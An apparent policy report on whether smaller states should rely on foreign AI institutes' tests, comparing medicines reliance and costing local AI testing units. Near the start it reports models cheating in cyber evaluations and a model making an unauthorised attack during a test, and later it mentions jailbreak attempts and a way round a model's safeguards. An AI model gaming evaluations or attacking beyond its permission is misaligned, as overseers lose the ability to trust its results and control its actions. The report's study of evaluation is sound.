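The letter names no product that a ministry could avoid, so it helps little with purchasing, but it does make it hard to treat the institute's tests as a guarantee. The institute's other publications also give reasons for caution. In 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out an unauthorised attack during one of its tests. In October 2025 its new interim director, Adam Beaumont, told reporters that government had to "resist false certainty", according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Officials who follow this output are unlikely to become complacent because of it.

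### Alarm that goes further than the evidence

The opposite error is to read more danger into an alarming result than the test found. After the British test of Mythos Preview in April 2026, Computing ran the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, though the article repeated the institute's caveats about the test conditions. In the same week, British ministers wrote an open letter asking company boards to make cybersecurity a "board-level priority".

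The experts in Epoch AI's review who thought the alarm was exaggerated had a point that Mythos was less exceptional than it seemed. The institute itself found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model able to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

The harm from overreacting depends on what a government does. Boards that patched their systems sooner after reading the letter lost little even if the sceptics were right, because the systems needed it anyway. A ministry that banned useful tools or paid for round-the-clock monitoring because of a headline could have wasted a lot of money. It might also take the next warning less seriously.

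Warnings lose their caveats much as reassurances do. The Downing Street release about the institute's letter omits the words "highly uncertain" and describes the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) kept the uncertainty about control, but also reported Burnham telling the committee that a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry had been "enabled using AI tools". Downing Street's written version was more careful, saying that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. A foreign official who briefed a minister from the committee hearing would have presented a suspicion as a fact.

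## Does reliance crowd out domestic capacity?

Australia allowed the ASR hip implant onto its market based on a European certificate, yet its own joint registry detected the fault before Britain's did. So a country can rely on foreign assessments and still have the domestic expertise to find problems. The crowding-out objection is that few countries will maintain both for long.

Observing a country at one point in time can't show whether foreign evaluations crowd out domestic capacity. A ministry with British reports but no AI testers may have dropped its plans for testers because the reports were free, or it may never have had the money to hire any. To find out which, a researcher would need to know what happened to budgets, staff and skills after the foreign results arrived, or compare the country with a similar one that had no such results.

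### What each account predicts

The simplest mechanism is the budget, since a finance minister with hospitals to fund may not pay for work that London gives away.

Reliance can also keep staff from gaining the experience of running tests, which teaches people how a test can go wrong. Officials who have only read finished reports may not know what to ask. After some years, the state may have nobody left who knows enough to dispute the foreign institute's findings.

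Defenders of reliance expect it to free scarce specialists for work that nobody abroad will do, such as checking what a tax chatbot tells people in the local languages. Joint tests might also train staff by having them work alongside more experienced teams.

Both accounts could be true of the same country at different times. Relying on foreign evaluations may free specialists in the first year, but by the third year the finance ministry may see cutting their posts as a way to save money. A short study will tend to favour reliance because it will miss any later cuts.

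| Account | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Budgets go elsewhere | Requests for testing staff fail more often once foreign results appear, and the refusals cite them |
| Staff never learn by testing | The full assessments that staff still do get slower or miss more |
| Nobody reads critically | Officials depart from the foreign conclusion less and less often, even where local conditions differ |
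| Reliance frees experts | Staff numbers hold steady and more hours go to local work |
| Joint work teaches | Participants take on harder jobs each time and later run tests alone |
| The state simply lacks means | Capacity was low before reliance began and is just as low in equally poor states without foreign results |

### Who controls a test

The fullest evidence on AI comes from Adan and colleagues, who asked what a country gains by taking part in evaluations and built a framework with four dimensions. *Power* covers who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority), and who controls the computing, data, money and model access the test needs (infrastructure authority). *Access* is the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, including for how long. *Adequacy* is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. *Independence* is whether the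 evaluator can choose a target, run the test, publish the result and carry on afterwards without anyone's approval.

They applied this to African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They closely examined 47 of more than 200 sources and kept twelve projects. Three researchers classified each project separately and then discussed their disagreements.

| Who designed the test | Who controlled computing and model access | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
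|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the multilingual joint test; two medical studies | None in the joint test; not assessed in the medical studies |
| Partly Africans | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the joint test of agents | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Africans | Partly Africans | InkubaLM | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | Sunbird AI's speech study; SAfriSenti | High |
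| Africans | Nobody, as no models ran | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Over their own analysis only |

Uhura is an example of a partly independent evaluation. Masakhane, an African research community, translated tests of science knowledge and truthfulness into six African languages and ran them on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its results independently, but either company could have cut off access to its models.

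The two projects with high independence suggest that a state can evaluate AI independently on a small budget if it chooses small questions. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, which the Hewlett Foundation paid for. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti classified the sentiment of more than 115,000 tweets using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Neither project tested anything like a frontier model's ability to hack a bank, and none of the twelve projects documents access to a model before its release.

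Computing was not always the obstacle, either. In one of the medical studies, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona, which did all its analysis there on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals had a use for the result, and the hardware was affordable, but they had no part in designing the test or analysing the data.

Adan and colleagues' main finding is that control over design alone never gave more than partial independence. They concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly built into their definitions, since being able to run and repeat a test is part of what they mean by independence. The problem is slightly bigger than they concede, because their coding rules define partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A team that controlled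 only design therefore could not have scored higher. The finding describes how often African teams are in this position, which is useful to know, but it can't confirm that the position limits them.

The count also depends on how one classifies funding. Adan and colleagues treat a foundation grant as belonging to the evaluator, because the foundation can't take it back midway, but they treat credits from a technology company as less fully the evaluator's own. If they had grouped grants with credits, Sunbird would have dropped out of the top group, leaving only SAfriSenti. The sample is also small, at twelve projects that happened to leave good public records.

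### Kenya, Canada and Australia in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues checked whether the pattern was limited to Africa by recording what each of the ten members of the international network did in the network's three published joint tests. The United States missed the third test, which leaves 29 records. Seven of these are nearly empty because the report on the first test names only the three institutes that led it.

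The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. The other institutes' roles varied. Australia did not lead an exercise, but it ran its own tests in both exercises for which its role is recorded. It tested in Mandarin in February 2025 and on hacking in July, when it also added its own measures. Canada translated and annotated answers in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote up both languages and helped analyse the hacking results, but it has no recorded model runs. Kenya began with the same kind of work in Kiswahili. By July it had built ten new tasks with simulated tools, which only one other non-lead institute did. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

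If institutes learn from joint work, their roles should become more demanding from one exercise to the next, and the records mostly fit this pattern. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office have no recorded model runs in February but ran tests in July, and Kenya moved from annotating to writing tasks. Japan went the other way, from running its own tests to annotating. However, five months is a short time to acquire a skill, and Singapore ran nearly all the multilingual tests itself in February, so part of the change probably reflects how the leads divided the work. It would be better evidence if one of these institutes had later repeated a joint test alone.

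The documents also can't show whether an institute chose its role. Canada may have agreed to specialise in languages. Lack of means is an unlikely explanation, because Canada is a rich country with a domestic developer, Cohere, that trains general-purpose models, though Schwab and colleagues place these below the frontier. Kenya may have specialised too, or it may have had no computing power to offer. Adan and colleagues stress that "not documented" means only that the reports don't mention something.

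Canada's experience also casts some doubt on the idea that staff learn only by running models. The Canadian team read through the Farsi transcripts and realised that failed tools were making agents look safer than they were. Annotators in Nairobi and Ottawa who read hundreds of raw transcripts can learn much more about how a test goes wrong than an official in a country outside the network who reads a ten-page public summary.

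Adan and colleagues want future exercises to give every participant direct access to the models and computing power, the lead on at least one type of harm, written access terms that last several years, and the right to keep using the data and tools it helped build. Kenya had some of this in July 2025, but the public record shows neither model access nor a right to rerun the tests. These conditions would address the worry that staff never learn by testing, but they would not help if a finance ministry refused to pay the staff.

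Kenya, the study's clearest case of participation without control, shows no sign of such a refusal. It has a permanent evaluation team with a mandate lasting several years. It lacks its own computing power, according to the public record, but nothing suggests that it dropped plans to buy computers because Singapore had some.

### South Africa's medicines backlog

Medicines regulators have relied on one another for much longer, so any effects on domestic capacity should appear sooner there. South Africa's new regulator, SAHPRA, inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications when it opened in 2018. Its predecessor had reviewed every application in full, and in 2017 a typical approval took 1,141 days. SAHPRA set up a separate project, with its own funding and staff, to clear the backlog. If a company could supply the unredacted assessment report of a trusted foreign regulator, such as the European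 Medicines Agency (EMA), SAHPRA's reviewers did a shorter, "abridged" review based on that report.

*Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023) compared abridged and full reviews within this project between August 2019 and December 2022. The table gives median times in calendar days.

| What reviewers assessed | Abridged review | Full review |
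|---|---|---|
| New medicines: manufacturing and quality | 125 | 284 |
| New medicines: clinical evidence | 230 | 329 |
| New medicines: whole process up to approval | 446 | 619 |
| Generics: quality and equivalence to the original | 122 | 272 |

Abridged reviews were clearly faster, but reliance may not explain the whole difference. Applications were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Only 20 to 30 percent of applications came with the foreign reports they needed, and one reviewer said that the quality of the paperwork depended on how established and well funded the company was. Such companies might have got through a full review faster too. Some of the researchers also work for SAHPRA.

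Full reviews, which used no foreign report, took 619 days, compared with 1,141 days in 2017. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the project's clock started when companies resubmitted their applications and the mix of medicines was different. Still, extra money, extra staff and a proper electronic system seem to have shortened reviews a good deal without reliance. South Africa took up reliance and spent more on its own reviewers at the same time, the opposite of what the budget mechanism predicts, though this was a special project with outside funding rather than a normal year's budget.

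Danks and colleagues also provide unintended evidence on whether reviewers still think for themselves. For 50 new medicines that had an abridged clinical review, they compared SAHPRA's official product information with the text the foreign regulator had approved. The sections on contraindications, which say who must not take the medicine, differed for 37 medicines, and the sections on fertility, pregnancy and breastfeeding differed for 42. One South African text listed 13 contraindications that were missing from the European version. Danks and colleagues see these differences as a failure of reliance. They suggest that the clinical reviewers were reluctant to trust foreign agencies, and they recommend a change of culture, although they allow that some differences may reflect the South African population.

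The same numbers suggest that reliance has not crowded out domestic capacity. Reviewers who had lost the ability or the nerve to disagree would not have added 13 contraindications to the EMA's text. The evidence would be stronger if someone had checked whether the additions were medically right and whether reviewers were making fewer of them by 2022 than in 2019.

New reviewers at SAHPRA said that foreign reports had taught them how to assess an application, write a good report and question a company. The evidence is a questionnaire and a group discussion among people who had been willing to join the project, but the claim is plausible. They had the full reports, including the foreign regulator's questions and the company's answers. Such reports were hard to get: applicants gave SAHPRA more than 130 letters allowing it to request them directly from foreign regulators, and it received fewer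 than five that way. AI institutes publish much less about a test, so a ministry that relies on their public summaries should expect to learn less than SAHPRA's recruits did.

Reliance can also save a great deal of work. SAHPRA needs about six months to complete its own inspection of a medicine factory, but only two to three hours to review the documents when a trusted authority has already inspected it. Danks and colleagues don't report what the inspectors did with the time saved. This matters because the argument that reliance frees experts depends on them using that time for something useful, such as watching for side effects among local patients.

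### One officer for fifteen states

The Caribbean Regulatory System handles medicines for fifteen states with a combined 17 million people. It considers only products that a trusted authority has already approved, checks that the version offered is the same, and recommends it to the member governments, which are supposed to accept or reject it within 60 days. From its start in 2016, the unit had one full-time technical officer and one or two part-timers, and a Gates Foundation grant paid for it.

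Liberti, Extavour and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines*, report that the median approval time rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 days in 2018, with about ten products each year. A part-timer covered the full-time post while it was vacant from December 2017 to March 2018, and the new officer then needed training. Applications also became more demanding, so the vacancy doesn't explain the whole delay, but the time files waited before anyone opened them more than tripled. Even a system that relies entirely on others needs staff to read the files, and this one had almost no spare staff.

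In the Caribbean, it makes little sense to speak of reliance crowding out national regulators. *Pharmaceutical procurement among public sector procurers in CARICOM* notes that some of these states have no medicines regulator to displace, so the public body that buys a medicine may be the only check on its quality. Reliance might discourage a government from creating a regulator, but Liberti and colleagues had no data on whether member states acted on the recommendations, let alone on what else their health ministries did.

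A small state may also be right not to create a regulator with all the powers of a large country's. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* recommends that such states carry out only some of the functions on WHO's list and do those properly. A government that deliberately gives up full reviews and spends the money on checking the medicines in its pharmacies loses a skill but little protection, so counting only full reviews would overstate the harm.

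### What comparisons between regulators can tell

WHO grades the maturity of national regulators from 1 to 4. *The World Health Organization Coalition of Interested Parties Network* describes level 1 as fragmented and reactive, and level 3 as a stable and functional system. If reliance wore down capacity, regulators that rely heavily might score lower.

Some figures seem to fit the idea that reliance crowds out domestic capacity. *Needs‐driven talent and competency development for the next generation of regulatory scientists* gives the share of applications that three African medicines regulators handled by reliance in 2020: 2.6 percent of 958 in Ghana, 11.6 percent of 191 in Zimbabwe, and 41 percent of 359 current applications in South Africa. Ghana reviewed 96 percent of its applications in full and reached the WHO's maturity level 3 that same year. Tanzania was the only African country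 to reach that level earlier, in 2018, according to *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*.

Ghana's reviewers may have become good by doing their own reviews, or Ghana may have relied less on others because its reviewers were already good. In interviews for *A Mixed Methods Study to Explore Relevant Metrics for a Results Framework*, regulators indicated that well-resourced agencies are unlikely to rely on others for approvals, because they think their own expertise is sufficient. The sample was small, but this possibility means that a simple comparison of regulators that rely more and less on others can't show whether reliance weakens domestic capacity.

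Latin America doesn't show a clear pattern either. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* examined the rules of 20 regulators, counting the Caribbean system as one, and found that 13 accept some form of reliance or recognition. The other seven are Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Honduras, Nicaragua and Venezuela. The Caribbean system relies on approvals from six Latin American regulators, which is a rough sign of their standing. Three of the six (Argentina, Colombia and Mexico) accept reliance themselves, and three (Brazil, Chile and Cuba) don't. So a regulator can use foreign work and still be good enough for others to rely on, and refusing foreign work doesn't guarantee quality.

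Joint work doesn't strengthen every regulator equally either. The regulators of the East African Community assess some medicines together, and several have sent staff to take part in WHO's own assessments. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* gives the 2021 levels of six of the seven regulators. One was at level 3, four were at level 1, the lowest grade, and one had not yet reached level 1. The joint procedure didn't stop one member from becoming strong, but without earlier grades, nobody can tell whether the four at level 1 were improving.

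Much of the evidence is about speed because regulators measure speed. The interviewees in the mixed-methods study judged reliance mainly by deadlines and days to market. Results from a pilot of the new African Medicines Agency, which makes recommendations for the continent, also focus on speed. *The African Medicines Agency* reports that Côte d'Ivoire approved a product within 2 working days of the agency's recommendation or listing and Zambia within 28. Skill is harder to measure, and *Capacity building in medicines development and regulation in Africa* says that the field still needs validated tools to tell whether its training programmes work and whether the effects last.

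None of these studies can distinguish crowding out from a lack of resources. To do that, researchers would have to track regulators' staff, budgets and the quality of their own reviews from before they began relying on others until years afterwards, and compare them with similar regulators that continued alone. South Africa comes closest to a before-and-after case, but it also replaced its regulator and computer system and changed its budget when it began relying on others.

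There is a strong case, though, for treating lack of resources as the default explanation for weak domestic capacity. *Implementation of a Framework for an Abridged Review Using Good Reliance Practices* reports that about 30 percent of national regulators lack the expertise, systems, people or money for their core functions. It is hard to believe that relying on foreign reports caused those shortages. The medicines record does count against the strongest form of the objection, that reliance always erodes an institution's own capacity.

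### New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the EU

New Zealand gets security advice through the Five Eyes partnership and has no AI institute, so at first it looks like the clearest case of crowding out in AI. In September 2026, several academics called for an AI institute or a national AI office. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, quotes Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington, who said that the country cannot compete in building huge models and should be a critical and responsible adopter. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, warned against centring the safety debate on frontier models when people are already suffering from sexualised deepfakes.

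Several of the academics wanted a body that could coordinate the country's universities, companies and agencies and represent it in international talks. There would be no talks among institutes to join if other countries had not built theirs, so foreign institutes can encourage a country to build its own as well as discourage it from doing so.

The Labour Party, then in opposition, had promised an Office of AI a few days earlier. FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that the office would sit in the prime minister's department, coordinate policy, develop standards and plan for workforce changes. The article does not list model testing among the office's tasks. Labour planned to fund the office from existing resources and align its approach with that of Australia, whose government already has an AI office.

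The election of 7 November has not yet decided what happens to this plan, so New Zealand has no AI office and no government that has promised one. WAM's *New Zealand election results show no parliamentary majority* (2026) reports that the final count on 27 November left the outgoing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour won 36. The most likely government is a centre-right one supported by the new Opportunity Party, which has seven seats. A group of Māori leaders has urged Labour to form a government with New Zealand First, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, which would have 70 seats, but Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, says his party's position on working with New Zealand First is unchanged (The Straits Times, *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power*). Reuters' *New Zealand National seeks recounts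 in two electorates* reported on 2 December that National had asked for recounts in two seats it lost by 81 and 173 votes, and that coalition talks were continuing.

ACT's leader, David Seymour, opposed Labour's plans, saying that New Zealand was already regulating AI through guidance to government departments and already had an online safety regulator. He did not argue that British or American tests made a New Zealand body unnecessary, as one would expect if foreign results were crowding out domestic ones. This is slight evidence, because it is one politician's reply on the day of an announcement and Labour wasn't proposing to test anything.

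The other three have built more, in different ways. The entries on joint tests cover only what the institutes' published reports record.

| | Domestic body | Recorded part in the joint tests of 2025 | Power to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | No AI office or institute | None, as it is outside the network | Existing regulators only |
| Canada | AI institute | Languages and analysis, no model runs | Advisory |
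| Australia | AI institute and AI office | Ran its own tests in both exercises | Advisory |
| EU | AI Office | Advice in February, model runs in July | Can enforce duties on developers |

Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the same intelligence partnership and can read the same British reports. Canada and Australia have set up institutes, but only Australia's has a record of running its own tests. So access to foreign knowledge doesn't by itself determine whether a country builds its own capacity. The comparison supports little more than that. New Zealand is much smaller than the other two and might have gone without an institute even if it had no partners. Canada may have the skill to run models but have left that job to others in 2025. An institute's role in joint tests is also a poor measure of its total capacity, because its staff can do a great deal that no joint report mentions.

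Unlike the other jurisdictions, the EU has a legal reason to develop its own skill. Its AI Office has to check whether developers meet binding duties, and companies can challenge its decisions if it can't assess a model competently. Schwab and colleagues found that nearly every other evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied has no power to act on its findings, and that four in five of the public bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI got their mandates before such models became an issue. The budget of an evaluation body without that power is easier to cut, because if its tests never lead to a decision, a minister can reasonably ask what the country would lose by reading British test results instead.

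New Zealand's next government will have to answer that question, even if it does so only by not funding an office in its first budget. If its cabinet papers record that officials costed a testing team, and why ministers turned it down, they would be better evidence of crowding out than anything in the comparison above.

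## What could a smaller state test for itself, and at what cost?

A finance ministry can estimate the cost of the staff and computers an AI testing team would need, but not the cost of pre-release access to models. Developers decide who gets that access, and in 2026 the US government became increasingly involved in those decisions.

### How access changed in 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. It was a restricted version of Mythos 5, which the company supplied only to selected companies and governments so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* explains that the company could not tell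 foreign users from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Before the launch, the British institute joined US officials and private testers in trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that they spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that works on a wide range of dangerous requests. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a much narrower trick, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later said that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards. It restored access to Mythos 5 for a few trusted US organisations on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. The commerce secretary,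 Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to impose them again.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which the British institute had not been able to test. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the company saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee the same. Neither gave a reason, though unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

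On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official, both unnamed. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and that OpenAI declined to comment. The US official said that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would be consistent with that policy if US agencies reviewed the model first.

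By the time of the report, the two companies had already launched their latest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. British testers could presumably have bought access to the public versions. They risked losing access to models before release, and perhaps to the versions with fewer safeguards that developers sometimes lend to testers.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express notes that he named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report and a Telegraph article about a White House U-turn. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model other than the Anthropic one.

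| Date | On the record | Unexplained, or from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| 12–30 June | Anthropic described the order and later restored both models | The exact security concern behind the order |
| 1 September | Anthropic and the institute's director said that only US organisations had Mythos 5.1 | The reason |
| 24 September | The British government said that it was working closely with the US and the companies | The White House request itself |
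| 12 October | The minister said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Whether the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were among them |

Foreign results can therefore stop at short notice, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests or to anything a smaller state has done. If a ministry requires a recent British result before it buys a model, its rules should also cover what happens when none arrives. The ministry could keep the version it has, or have its own staff test the new one. The June order also made Fable 5 itself unavailable for 18 days, so a clinic in Lima that depended on it would have needed another supplier during that time.

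A smaller state could not have tested Mythos 5.1 by founding a national institute, because no institute outside the United States had access to the model. ITPro's *Reports* quotes Narayan in August calling Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and something it shared only with the US. Britain has worked with the developers for years and has close intelligence ties with Washington, but its institute has no legal power to make a company provide a model. A new institute in a smaller state would start with fewer such ties and the same lack of legal power. Narayan said in October that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

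### What the existing institutes cost

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at about £66 million a year and that of its American counterpart, CAISI, at $10 million. In May, a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished gave the same American figure and a British total of £360 million, which probably covers several years. At the exchange rate in that article, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the American budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists an additional £120 million for the institute in Britain's October Budget and £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff.

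The American figure probably leaves out a lot. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the US has also had a classified process for testing models since June.

Other governments have started with much less than Britain. Canada pledged C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in November 2024. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre that the government funded with S$50 million in 2022, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million for a new institute in its national AI plan of December 2025. These are opening pledges, so current spending may differ. The amounts are also a poor guide to what each institute does, since Singapore's did far more of the joint testing than Canada's.

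A smaller state could perhaps afford a budget like Canada's, but it could do much of the work it needs, such as local tests before a purchase, with less money and without a developer's permission.

### Tests that need no special access

Developers sell most of their released models through a paid interface, an online service that lets a customer's software send prompts and collect the replies. tbreak, a technology site, reports that Anthropic lists the United Arab Emirates as a supported country for this service and that Fable 5.1 is generally available on paid plans. A testing unit in Abu Dhabi could therefore examine Fable 5.1 as soon as it went on sale, in time to advise ministries that wanted to buy it.

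A paying customer gets the model with its safeguards on. This is the right version to test before a health ministry buys a chatbot, since patients would use it. But the unit would learn much less from it about what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards. When British testers measured Astra's hostile actions, OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange.

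Testing through a paid interface also carries some risks. After the June order, Anthropic added a safeguard to Fable 5 that blocks certain requests and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Unless testers record which model wrote each reply, they may score Opus's answers as Fable's. Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, so a health ministry should test it on invented patient records. A unit that plans to send hundreds of dangerous prompts should tell the developer first, because the company may otherwise mistake the testers for criminals and close their account.

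Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that the state has already downloaded, which is a great advantage over these services. The unit can run the same model on the same questions years later and know that any change in the results comes from its own testing. It can also test the model with its safeguards removed, as a criminal might use it.

The best downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a gap of four to seven months also held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, downloadable models with similar hacking skills would have arrived between August and November. So when the institute reports an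 alarming result for a closed model, a cyber agency elsewhere can take it as a warning that anyone may be able to download something similar within about half a year. The agency can then check by testing new downloadable models itself. The gap may be different for biology, and the institute's figures don't cover how well these models handle Hausa or Khmer.

The unit could run its tests with Inspect, a free tool from the British institute, instead of writing its own software. A tester supplies a list of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers and the name of a model. Inspect sends each item to the model, lets it use software tools in an isolated environment if the task calls for them, marks the answers and saves the full transcript. To test another model, the tester changes the name and runs Inspect again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and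 independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States. A state that uses it can run other people's published tests with little extra work, and its staff will already know the tool if they join a foreign team. If Britain stopped maintaining Inspect, that would be a nuisance, but users could keep running their existing copies because the code is open. However, Inspect does not include the secret questions about weapons, so a new unit could not do everything the British institute does with this tool alone.

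A local test can start from questions people have already asked. If a tax office wants a chatbot, officials could choose 200 questions from its old correspondence, remove personal details and write down what a correct answer to each must contain. The testing unit would put every question to each candidate model in each official language. Two speakers of that language would then mark every reply without knowing which model wrote it.

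With 200 questions, a measured error rate of 10 percent could be off by about four percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 questions, it could be off by about two. The smaller test is enough to reject a model that gets a third of the answers wrong, but not to choose between two that get 8 and 10 percent wrong. The tax office should repeat the test after each major update and keep some of the questions secret, since a supplier that has seen them all could tune its product to pass.

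### The sum for a local testing unit

The estimate below is for a unit of eight people that tests five models in three languages, four times a year. The cost of testing agents is based on the academic project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. The unit would spend about $40,000 on agent tests in each round.

The estimate for the language tests is based on 700 prompts, about as many as in the network's multilingual exercise. Five models would give 3,500 answers in each language. If two people spend three minutes each on every answer, marking would take 350 hours per language, or 4,200 hours a year for three languages and four rounds. Generating the models' replies would cost very little because they are short.

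The pay and the price of servers are round guesses, which a ministry should replace with its own figures.

| Item | Sum | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 people × $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Agent tests | 4 rounds × $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Marking by native speakers | 4,200 hours × $15 | $63,000 |
| Rented servers for open-weight models | 2,000 hours × $25 | $50,000 |
| Total | | $1,073,000 |

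The total is about a ninth of CAISI's budget and an eightieth of the British institute's. Three-quarters of it is pay, which is the least certain item. People who can test AI models can often earn far more at a company, and if the unit had to double its salaries, the total would rise to almost $1.9 million. Britain has recruited good people on lower pay than the private sector offers, but it could promise them early access to the newest models. A unit in a smaller state would probably have to offer something else, such as a say in which systems the country buys.

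The British institute's budget gives a much higher figure. It works out to about £660,000 (roughly $880,000) a year for each of 100 technical staff, so eight people would cost about $7 million a year. But the budget also covers research, grants and far more computing than a local unit would use.

Testing whether a model can take over a whole network would add more to the cost. The British institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated company network, each with up to 100 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model on one network this way would cost up to $5,000. Testing five models on two networks four times a year would cost up to $200,000, plus the cost of building the networks. A unit with a budget of $1 million should rely on foreign tests for this, because their results apply locally better than those of most other tests.

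### Between full dependence and a full institute

A government that cannot afford eight testers could start with three people whose main job is to read. When the British institute publishes a result, they would check which version of the model it tested, how many attempts it made, whether the safeguards were on and whether anyone in the country uses the model, then write a page for the officials who have to act. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Three people could not have tested those models in time, but they could have told ministers that day what the finding meant if somebody had already listed which government websites ran on PHP.

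A reading team would cost about $300,000 a year at the same pay. Its members could lose their skills if they never ran a test, so each should run a small one every month or so with Inspect and an inexpensive model.

Several states could also share a unit. Suppose five governments with different languages pay for 12 staff ($1.2 million), one set of agent tests ($160,000), language tests for each member ($315,000) and the same servers ($50,000). The total is $1.725 million, or $345,000 each, about a third of the cost of a separate unit. The governments would have to agree on who hires the director, whose purchases come first and whether members can publish results that embarrass a neighbour's supplier. Each would also need someone in its own government to read the findings. The Caribbean medicines system slowed when its only full-time technical post fell vacant, so a shared unit should have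 at least two people for every essential job.

A secondment, in which an official works for another country's institute for a year or so, is the cheapest way to learn how frontier tests work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement that makes exchanges between the British and Australian institutes possible. Secondments suit countries that already have a team, because an official with nowhere to use the new skills at home may well stay at the foreign institute or join a company.

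The host may also be unable to show a foreign official everything. The June order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, so an Australian on secondment in London would have lost access to Fable 5 along with their British colleagues.

| Option | Rough cost per year | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading team of three | $300,000 | Explain foreign results to ministers and buyers | Test systems for each purchase |
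| Share in a regional unit | $345,000, plus a reader at home | Test products in local languages | Put one member's needs first every time |
| Local unit of eight | $1.1 million | Test what the state buys, and open-weight models | Test unreleased models or build large cyber ranges |
| Institute on the American scale | $10 million or more | Work with developers, if they agree | Compel them, unless the law changes |

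A secondment can go with any of these. The state would normally keep paying the official's salary, and perhaps the rent in London.

### What Britain offers other countries

Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 AI partnership in October 2026, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer carries the new text. The two governments will work on compatible security standards, share sensitive findings through Five Eyes channels, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The text includes no budget, staff numbers or dates.

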